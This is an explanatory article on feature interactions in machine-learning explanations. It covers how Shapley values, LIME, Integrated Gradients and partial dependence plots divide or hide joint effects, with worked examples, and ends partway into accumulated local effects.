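# Feature interactions in machine-learning explanations: what single-feature scores leave out, and what the surveys say

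## What a feature interaction is

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs on a machine-learning model's output that cannot be split into separate contributions from each input. The inputs, or features, may be the words of a film review, the patches of an image or the columns of a table about patients. A common example comes from sentiment analysis, where a model reads a review and outputs a number for how favourable it is. The word "good" usually raises that number but lowers it when it follows "not". Assigning each word a fixed number cannot account for both effects, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) use "not good" as an example in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, along with image patches of a dog's ears, nose and eyes, which jointly support the label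 "dog".

Interactions pose a problem for explanation because many popular methods are feature attributions, which give each feature one score for its part in a prediction. Three such methods dominate the literature. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near one input and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Integrated Gradients, also from 2017, follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and accumulates the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

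*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If the model's sensitivity to wind changes with the temperature, the contributions of wind and temperature are intertwined. An attribution method will still return a score for each, but the two scores don't show the link.

### The formal definition

Two features interact if the effect of changing one of them on the model's output depends on the value of the other. Friedman and Popescu (2008) start from this idea in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* and, for numeric features, require the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ to be nonzero somewhere. This test fails for many neural networks because their outputs are piecewise linear, so second derivatives are zero almost everywhere even when features interact.

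An equivalent definition avoids derivatives. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, count two features as free of interaction if the function is a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second. For a set S of features the condition for no interaction becomes

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x without xᵢ), with one term for each feature i in S.

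The features in S interact if no choice of the functions fᵢ makes this equation true. Each fᵢ can be any function of all the features except one member of S.

The textbook example of an interaction is a regression with a product term, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, but features can interact without one. In sin(x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ from 0 to π/2 changes the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0, and from 1 to 0 when x₂ is π/2. If the function could be written as g(x₁) + h(x₂), that step would change the output by g(π/2) − g(0) whatever the value of x₂. It therefore can't be written that way, and the two features interact. A formula can also contain a product without an interaction. For positive inputs, for example, log(x₁x₂) equals log x₁ + log x₂.

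Whether a function has an interaction depends on the scale of its output, as the logarithm shows. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, illustrate this with a study of lung cancer. Relative to people who neither smoked nor had been around asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people with asbestos exposure 10.2 times, and people with both 43.1 times. If the two extra risks added, the last figure would be 30.9; if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The observed 43.1 was not significantly different from 30.9 but was significantly lower than 221.3. The data therefore give no clear evidence of an interaction on the risk scale, but show a negative one on the logarithmic scale. Anyone who explains a classifier also has to choose a scale, since its output can be read as a probability or as log-odds.

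Some interactions remain under every such change of scale. In another of Berrington de González and Cox's examples, women of normal weight who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it, while among obese women the ratio was 0.67. The therapy's association with risk reverses direction between the two groups, just as the effect of "good" reverses after "not". No increasing transformation of the output can undo such a reversal.

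### Main effects and order

A feature's main effect is the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. In the regression above, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are main effects. The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so an interaction between two features has order two. "Higher-order" means order three or more.

Three features can interact in every pair and still have no three-way interaction. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, which meets the definition of "no interaction" among the three because each term leaves one feature out. By contrast, x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃ has a three-way interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has a pairwise interaction in its first term and a three-way interaction in its second.

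But a triple can interact only if all three of its pairs do, and the same rule applies to larger sets. This narrows the search for interactions. Ten features form 1,013 sets of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. A researcher who has tested the pairs needs to test only the triples whose pairs were all found to interact.

### Removing a feature: baselines and value functions

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole function. Measuring an interaction at a particular input requires comparing the model's output with and without certain features, but most models cannot run with an input missing. Every removal-based method therefore needs a rule for what "absent" means. The rule yields a value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects this approach to game theory most broadly, treating the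 features as players, S as a coalition and v(S) as what the coalition earns.

Three rules are in common use.

- **Fixed baseline.** Replace each absent feature with its value in a chosen reference input, the baseline: zero, say, or the average of the data.
- **Marginal average.** Draw the absent features from the dataset at large, without regard to the values of the features that remain, and average the outputs.
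- **Conditional average.** Draw the absent features only from cases that match the present one on the features that remain, and average the outputs.

The marginal rule amounts to averaging over many baselines, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. It and the conditional rule are by far the most common in practice, and both have drawbacks. The marginal rule can pair a house's real latitude with another house's longitude, which may place the house in the sea. The model's output there means little, because training never covered such a case. The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but it is harder to estimate and can credit a feature the model never uses because that feature correlates with one the model does use. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, Enouen and Liu argue against ignoring correlations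 in the data, but acknowledge that researchers who want to know which inputs would change the output have a reason to prefer the marginal rule.

### The pure interaction effect

With a value function in hand, the pure interaction effect of a set is what the set adds beyond all its smaller subsets. For a pair it is

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set, with every feature absent. The two single values each include the starting output v(∅), so subtracting both removes it once too often, and the last term puts it back. For three features the same bookkeeping subtracts the three pairs, adds the three singles and subtracts v(∅). The general rule, inclusion and exclusion, is

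m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S.

An example is the function f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The four values are v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 2, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 3 and v({1,2}) = f(1, 1) = 9. The first feature alone adds 2 and the second alone adds 3. Together they add a further 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4. These three pure effects equal the coefficients of the formula and sum to 9, the whole change in output.

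Mathematicians call these quantities Möbius coefficients, and game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. They are the only numbers for which, for every set T, the coefficients of T's subsets add up to v(T). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that d features give 2ᵈ coefficients, which is too many to read. Coarser scores summarize them. The Shapley value, for example, divides each coefficient equally among the features in its set.

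The coefficients came out as 2, 3 and 4 only because the baseline was (0, 0). For a function of this form, Fumagalli and colleagues derive the pair's effect as 4(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where (b₁, b₂) is the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the pure effects at (1, 1) become 2, 2.5 and 1, because most of the product term now counts towards the main effects. With a baseline of (0, 1), the pair's effect is zero, since x₂ is the same in the baseline and the input. A nonzero pair effect under a fixed baseline proves that the function is not additive, but a zero effect at one input does not rule out an interaction at others.

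The same arithmetic applies to a real model, with words in place of numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model returned about 0.81, compared with about 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative effect by itself, while its pairs with "bad" and "enjoyable" both received strongly positive interaction scores. Those scores also included part of the effects of larger sets of words. The pattern fits how "but" is used in English, to signal that an unfavourable remark is about to be outweighed.

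### Interaction is not correlation

A feature interaction is a property of the model and concerns how its output responds to its inputs. Feature dependence, such as correlation, is a property of the data and concerns which inputs tend to occur together. Sorokina and colleagues insist on this distinction and warn that some researchers say features "interact" when they move together, as people might in everyday speech. Wind and temperature may be uncorrelated across the year and still interact in the rental model, or they may be closely correlated while the model simply adds their effects.

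The choice of value function can make this distinction less clear. For the same function f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ and input (1, 1), if the two features are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half, the three removal rules give three different sets of pure effects.

| Rule for absent features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
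| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Marginal average | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Conditional average | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing that x₁ is 1 means that x₂ is also 1, so either feature alone brings the output to 9. Adding the second feature changes nothing, and the pair's score of −4.5 cancels the double counting. Without the product term, the function is 2x₁ + 3x₂, which is purely additive. The fixed baseline and the marginal average both correctly give the pair a score of zero, but the conditional average gives −2.5. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general result for correlated, normally distributed features, showing that a linear model can receive a nonzero interaction score even though it has no interactions by definition. To interpret a nonzero score, a reader needs to know which removal rule produced it.

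Interaction and dependence can also mask each other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two cases in which features predict an outcome. In the first, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ and the features are independent. In the second, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + √6X₁X₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone accounts for half the variance of the outcome, and the two together account for all of it. The interaction increases the pair's predictive power relative to the sum of the individual features' predictive power, and the correlation decreases it. With these numbers the two effects cancel exactly, so measuring the predictive power of every subset of features would not distinguish the two cases.

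Correlation also causes problems during training. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical in the training data, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly identical too, and a model may learn the product when the real relation involves only one feature. Friedman and Popescu call an interaction that is in the model but not in the real relation a spurious interaction. An explanation that reports it describes the model correctly but would mislead a scientist studying nature.

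### Detecting and scoring, and where the idea came from

Interaction detection finds which sets of features interact, while scoring measures the size of a given set's effect, often for one prediction. The two can give different answers because an interaction can be clearly present but contribute little to the output, as Friedman and Popescu caution. Detection can be useful by itself. When Sorokina and colleagues analysed counts of wild birds, they found a strong interaction between year and location. An eye disease was spreading slowly out of the north-eastern United States, so the yearly change in bird numbers depended on the region.

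Detection also has a much longer history. Tsang and colleagues start their survey's timeline with the factorial experiment at Rothamsted, an English research station where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert began agricultural trials in 1843. A factorial experiment covers every combination of the treatments, for example two fertilisers separately, together and not at all. Testing each fertiliser only by itself cannot reveal an interaction, because no plot receives both, but many researchers of the time preferred to investigate one question at a time.

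Ronald Fisher, who worked at Rothamsted, supplied the statistical method, analysis of variance. Its two-way form, from 1925, splits the variation in a table of results into a part associated with the rows, a part associated with the columns and a remainder, which includes any interaction. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was his first attempt to set out principles for designing such trials, and he expanded it into a book in 1935. According to *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments* (Bailey, 2017), the book explained interaction in the way still used today, as the effect of one factor depending on the level of the other.

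Enouen and Liu credit John Tukey with singling out non-additivity as the key property of an interaction. His 1949 test of additivity was for tables with only one observation for each combination. In such a table, a full set of interaction terms would fit the data perfectly and leave nothing from which to estimate random error, so Tukey tested for a single pattern, a constant multiplied by the product of the row effect and the column effect. This uses only one unit of the information in the table, which is why the test is called "one degree of freedom for nonadditivity", a name recorded by Speed (2002) in *John W. Tukey's contributions to analysis of variance*. The test can miss interactions of any other shape. The two papers of 2008 avoided this limitation by looking for interactions with flexible models built from decision trees, which do not require the researcher to guess the form of the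 interaction in advance.

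## What one score per feature cannot show

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not search for interactions, but interactions still affect their scores, because all three work from the model's outputs, which include every joint effect. Critics often say that such methods "ignore" interactions. This can mean that a method leaves interactions out of its own simplified model, divides them among the features involved, or does not display them. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) use more than one of these senses in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, writing first that popular attribution methods "mostly ignore" interactions and later that the scores have interactions "lumped together" in them. Interactions lumped into the scores have not been left out, although a reader of the scores cannot see them.

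### Leaving out, dividing and not displaying

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, classes LIME as a local surrogate method, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original near one input. LIME's simpler model is linear, so it has no term for interactions between features.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, so f = x₁x₂x₃. If all eight combinations of present and absent words count equally, the best linear fit is −¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₃. With all three words present, the fit gives ½ where the model gives 1. The three coefficients, which would be zero without the interaction, capture part of it, and the rest remains as error. LIME normally gives nearby samples more weight, which changes the numbers but does not add the missing x₁x₂x₃ term.

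The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients instead divide the interaction among the words. For the same model, with all three words absent as the baseline, both methods give each word a score of ⅓. The scores sum to 1, which is the whole change in output.

Neither approach shows the interaction. A list with one score per feature has no entry for a pair or a triple, so a reader who sees three scores of ⅓ cannot tell whether each word adds ⅓ by itself or the words have an effect only together. Every method that returns such a list has this limitation, however accurately it handles the interaction when computing the scores. Interaction indices add the missing entries by scoring sets of features.

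### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

The division follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over all orders of adding the features. In any one order, adding feature i to the set S of features already present changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Because the value of a set is the sum of the pure effects of all its subsets, this change is the sum of the pure effects m(T) over the sets T that contain i and whose other members are already in S. Each pure effect is therefore credited entirely to whichever feature in its set is added last.

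Over all possible orders, each member of T arrives last equally often, so each receives an equal share:

φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain feature i.

Let φᵢ be the Shapley value of feature i. For the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the pure effects are 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and 4 for their interaction. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so φ₁ = 2 + 4/2 = 4 and φ₂ = 3 + 4/2 = 5. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders gives the same scores. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 7. If x₂ comes first, it adds 3 and x₁ then adds 6. The averages are 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which sum to 9, the function's value at (1, 1).

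Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for this function by averaging the output's sensitivity to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At a fraction α of the way along, the sensitivity is 2 + 4α for x₁ and 3 + 4α for x₂, so the averages from α = 0 to 1 are 4 and 5. The two methods give different scores when one feature has a higher power than the other in the product. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of ⅔ and x₂ a score of ⅓, while the Shapley value gives each ½.

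### Fourteen methods as rules for division

Many other attribution methods also amount to rules for dividing interactions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands the model's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant multiplied by powers of features' distances from their baseline values. The terms that contain exactly the same features add up to the pure interaction effect of that set of features. The paper then writes the scores of fourteen methods, which do not include LIME, as weighted sums of these terms, so the methods differ only in their weights.

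One example is a model that recognises a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each, which sum to 5. Occlusion-1 scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is removed. It gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These scores sum to 9 rather than 5 because the interaction term, worth 2, is counted in full for each of the three objects.

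Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, give no part of a term to a feature outside that term's set, and distribute each term exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods meet all three requirements, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion-1 fails the third. Deng and colleagues add that meeting the requirements does not make a method ideal. The requirements also do not determine how to divide a term among its features, so both ½ and ⅔ are acceptable scores for x₁ in x₁²x₂.

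Gradient×Input includes interactions in its scores, although Deng and colleagues describe it as covering only first-order terms. The method multiplies each feature's value by the output's slope in that feature. Their description would be correct if the slope were measured at the baseline, but the method measures it at the input, where interactions have already changed it. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so the method gives each feature a score of 1 and counts the interaction twice.

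The numerical check of the theory is also narrow. For seven of the methods, the predicted scores came within 3% of the real ones on small networks that classify handwritten digits. But the team used smooth activation functions, because a Taylor series needs derivatives that many common networks lack. They also made each baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the check gives little information about the more usual baseline of a blank image.

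### Different functions with the same scores

A single score combines a feature's main effect with its share of every interaction, so functions that behave differently can receive identical scores. The table shows four functions of two features at the input (1, 1). The baseline is (0, 0), so removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Pure effect of the pair | Scores | Output after removing either feature |
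|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | −2 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The product x₁x₂ needs both features, so removing one takes the output from 1 to 0. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has no interaction, and removing one feature lowers the output to ½. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, either feature is enough, so removing one leaves the output at 1. Someone who sees only the scores of ½ and ½ cannot tell which of these three outcomes to expect. Switching between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients does not help, because they give the same scores in all four rows.

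In the last row, both features score zero, as they would if the model never used them. But adding either feature to the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, and then adding the other lowers it back to 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added second, so its average contribution is zero.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use this function as a hypothetical model of university admissions. The model scores applicants by g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. It admits anyone with a positive score. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero in the data, gender and department both get SHAP values of zero for the woman's rejection.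 An auditor who took zero to mean that the model didn't use gender would miss the discrimination.

With two features, each score is the midpoint between what the feature adds to the baseline by itself and what it adds when the other feature is already present. The loss of information grows quickly with the number of features, and with ten, an attribution reduces 1,023 pure effects to ten scores.

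Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, reports such quantities separately, giving each feature a standalone effect and an effect in the context of all the other features. Rules then assign each feature one of six labels. The features of the four functions in the table are labelled, in order, "amplified", "standalone", "redundant" and "reversed". Oh applied the labels to eight real datasets with six families of models. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values, 45% to 57% received different labels. This share could change with the threshold for the smallest effect worth reporting, by default a tenth of the output's standard deviation. Even so, the ambiguity in the table clearly also occurs in models of real data. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, smoking had a large standalone effect, and the interaction part of its effect changed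 sign at a body-mass index of 30.

### The axioms behind the even split

Supporters of the Shapley value often defend it by its axioms. Four requirements together allow only one way to assign scores:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the whole change in output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
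- **Additivity:** the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

The even split of interactions follows from these requirements. Additivity allows each pure effect to be treated as a separate game and the results to be added up. Within each game, the features involved in the effect are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. The dummy requirement gives all other features zero, and efficiency makes the scores add up to the effect.

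Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, who also wrote *Shapley Residuals*, had questioned this defence a year earlier in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The paper points out that dropping any one of symmetry, dummy and additivity allows other rules. It singles out additivity, which a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without additivity, a rule could divide the whole output equally among all features that are not dummies. In a linear model, that rule would give a feature with a coefficient of 100 the same score as one with a coefficient of 1, which would be useless as a measure of importance.

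But the Shapley value itself treats a product in much the same way. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If even one feature is missing, the average output is zero, so the only pure effect is that of the full set. The Shapley value splits this effect equally, giving each feature a score of f(x)/d. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores ½. Yet raising the first feature by one unit adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by one unit adds 10. The equal scores are defensible as a division of credit, since the output would average zero if either feature were missing, but they hide this hundredfold difference from someone deciding which feature to change.

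### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* proposes keeping the Shapley value and adding a warning to it. The method treats each set of features as a corner of a cube with one dimension per feature. An edge joins two sets that differ by one feature, and its value is the change in output when that feature is added. For a given feature, the method keeps the values on the edges that add it and sets all others to zero. It then looks for corner values whose differences match these edge values. An exact match exists only if the feature adds the same amount to every set. Otherwise, the method uses the closest solution by least squares. In either case, the full set's value minus the empty set's value is the feature's Shapley value, and the mismatch left on the edges is its Shapley residual.

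For x₁x₂, the closest solution for the first feature has the value 0 at the empty set, ¼ at {1}, −¼ at {2} and ½ at the full set. The Shapley value is ½, as before, and each of the four edges has a mismatch of ¼, either positive or negative. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the mismatch is zero on every edge, so the residual distinguishes the two functions even though their Shapley values are the same.

Kumar and colleagues give a similar case with three features. At (1, 1, 1), every feature has a score of 1 in both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, but in the second function x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual. The residual of the set {x₂, x₃} is zero, which shows that the two features interact only with each other.

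Their demonstration on real data uses a small decision tree that estimates the probability that an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the average prediction is 0.24. Knowing only the light level raises it to 0.40, knowing only the hour gives 0.25, and knowing both gives 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 by itself but subtracts 0.24 once the hour is known, and its Shapley value is the average, −0.04. In terms of pure effects, this score is the sum of light's main effect, 0.16, and half of the pair effect of −0.40. The score is close to zero because these two large contributions nearly cancel, and a large residual is a sign of this.

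The experiments report only the overall length of the residuals. For two features, this length is half the absolute value of the pair's pure effect, so it is the same for x₁x₂, where both features are necessary, as for x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where either is enough. Kumar and colleagues find that with conditional averages, correlation makes residuals nonzero even for an additive model, just as it does with pure effects. Calculating residuals requires the value of every set of features, which restricts the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether people make better decisions when they see residuals.

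### Scores and the effect of a change

People often read a positive score as advice to increase the feature. That reading can be wrong even in a model with one feature, where no interaction is possible. Kumar and colleagues use the model 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the feature scores 2 there. But 2 is the model's maximum, so any change in x from 1 lowers the output.

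Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. They imagine a user who wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a small interval around its present value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them from the scores alone. The theorem states that

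specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity here is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss already reaches the bound, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A complete method's scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which is the efficiency requirement. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The proof also requires a feature that can vary continuously around its current value, a baseline with some weight outside the interval of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour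 inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. With one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and the function is rising at x = 1. A second function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily through 1 at x = 1. The score is again 1, but this function is falling at x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

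The theorem does not depend on interactions, because one feature is enough for a counterexample. Adding interaction scores to the explanation would therefore not remove the problem. The theorem also differs from the result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which concerns rankings of correlated features.

The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, so scores could still be informative for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used the scores in two separate tasks, to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving each feature by up to a tenth of its range and running the model again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were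 close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

LIME sometimes has an advantage, even though it is the method that leaves interactions out, because both tasks concern small changes to one feature. Close to a given input, a smooth model is nearly linear, so the joint term that LIME drops is small. SHAP and Integrated Gradients account for the whole interaction between the baseline and the input, much of which may be unrelated to how the model behaves near the input. The theorem has exceptions for the same reason. All these methods recover a linear model correctly, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

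Someone who wants to know the effect of a change can also make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the model's steepness has a known limit. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and the aim is to find out whether moving a feature by up to 5% can shift the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such a sensitivity in a single feature about 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features because, in the worst case, the output responds only to a few particular combinations.

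### When dividing the credit is the point

The Shapley value was designed to divide a joint gain, and one of its explicit fairness rules is that interchangeable contributors get equal shares. Two business partners who earn nothing separately and 100 together have equal claims to the money. They also have equal claims if each could have earned the 100 alone, or if each brought in 50. These cases correspond to the first three functions in the table above. The two features are interchangeable in each function, so scores of ½ and ½ are right as a division of credit.

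A lender might want to split the gap between an applicant's predicted risk and the average risk into parts that add up exactly. Shapley values do this, though the average may not correspond to any real applicant. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can explain why a model gave a particular output and not its average output.

However, Kumar and colleagues doubt that people want explanations of this form. They borrow an example from the philosophy of explanation, about a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, but a reader cannot tell from the scores of ⅙ that removing either mutation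 alone would make no difference.

The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues describes the axioms as a strong theoretical justification for the faithfulness of Shapley values. The four axioms justify how credit is divided among features, but none of them refers to what happens when someone changes a feature. In additive models, where each feature makes a separate contribution, the division of credit also shows the effect of removing a feature. Enouen and Liu note that feature attributions rest on the same reasoning as these models. With a fixed baseline and no interactions, a feature's score is exactly the drop in output when that feature returns to its baseline value, whatever values the other features take. The score still does not predict the effect of moving the feature to some third value, as the model 2 − (x − 1)² demonstrates.

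When features interact, we cannot even use a feature's score to predict what happens when that feature is removed, and a score near zero is the easiest to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. But a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others could also have a value near zero. To find out whether dropping a criterion matters, the analysts would have to recompute the hazard ratio without it, with the other criteria set as they plan to use them.

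## How averages over a dataset hide interactions

Attribution methods explain one prediction at a time. Other tools describe a whole model by averaging its behaviour over a dataset, and opposite effects can cancel in the average, as they can in a Shapley value. The best known of these tools, the partial dependence plot, shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001.

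### Partial dependence

To draw the plot for x₁, an analyst sets x₁ to the same value in every row of the dataset, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all n rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve

PD₁(x₁) = (1/n) Σ f(x₁, other features of row i), summed over all n rows.

Each point on the curve is the value v({1}) under the marginal rule for absent features.

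Suppose f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is independent of x₁ and equally likely to be +1 or −1. At any value of x₁, half the rows give an output of x₁ and the other half give −x₁, so the average is zero. A plot of this average against x₁ is a flat line, as it would be for a feature the model never used. Yet raising x₁ by 1 changes the output in every row, increasing it by 1 where x₂ is +1 and decreasing it by 1 where x₂ is −1.

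Trained models show the same cancellation. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises by 6 for each unit of X₂ when X₃ is at least zero and falls by 6 otherwise, then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest's partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, while the curve for X₁ rose clearly, even though X₁ has half the effect of X₂ in any single case.

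A slope in the curve can also mislead. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the outcome did not depend on X₁, but the curves from forests trained on 100 cases varied from one sample to the next. A single curve does not show this variation, so they recommend refitting the model several times and comparing the results.

### Individual curves

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots use the same calculation without the averaging. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one curve for each row to show how the output for that row would change with the feature. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For x₁x₂, the ICE plot has a rising line for half the rows and a falling line for the other half, and the two cross at zero.

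If x₁ has no interactions, the function has the form g(x₁) + h(other features), and all the curves have the same shape at different heights. Curves with different shapes reveal an interaction. If the different heights make the shapes hard to compare, the analyst can shift the curves to start from a common point or plot their slopes instead. For x₁x₂, the slopes are +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1 at every value of x₁.

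Goldstein and colleagues applied the plots to a random forest that predicts the median house price in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, falling slightly. But the individual curves rose for some districts and fell for others, producing differences of up to about 14% of the price range. When the team coloured the curves by average number of rooms, they saw that the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in districts with smaller ones.

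The curves do not show which other feature causes the spread. Goldstein and colleagues had to pick the number of rooms themselves as the feature to colour by, and colouring becomes less useful when several features are involved. The curves also describe the model rather than the data. In the simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the slopes for X₂ differed most when X₂ was near zero. The formula that generated the data gives slopes of 6 and −6 at every value of X₂, so the larger difference near zero came from the fitted forest.

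An analyst who suspects that two features interact can plot partial dependence on both as a surface. For f = x₁x₂, the surface is x₁x₂, which shows the whole interaction. But averaging can hide interactions among three or more features in these surfaces too. If f = x₁x₂x₃ and all three features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the surface for every pair is flat.

### Accumulated local effects

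Because partial dependence follows the marginal rule, it also runs the model on unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to 200 data points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at small values because the calculation paired a small x₁ with large values of x₂, where the tree had no training data and greatly overestimated the outcome.

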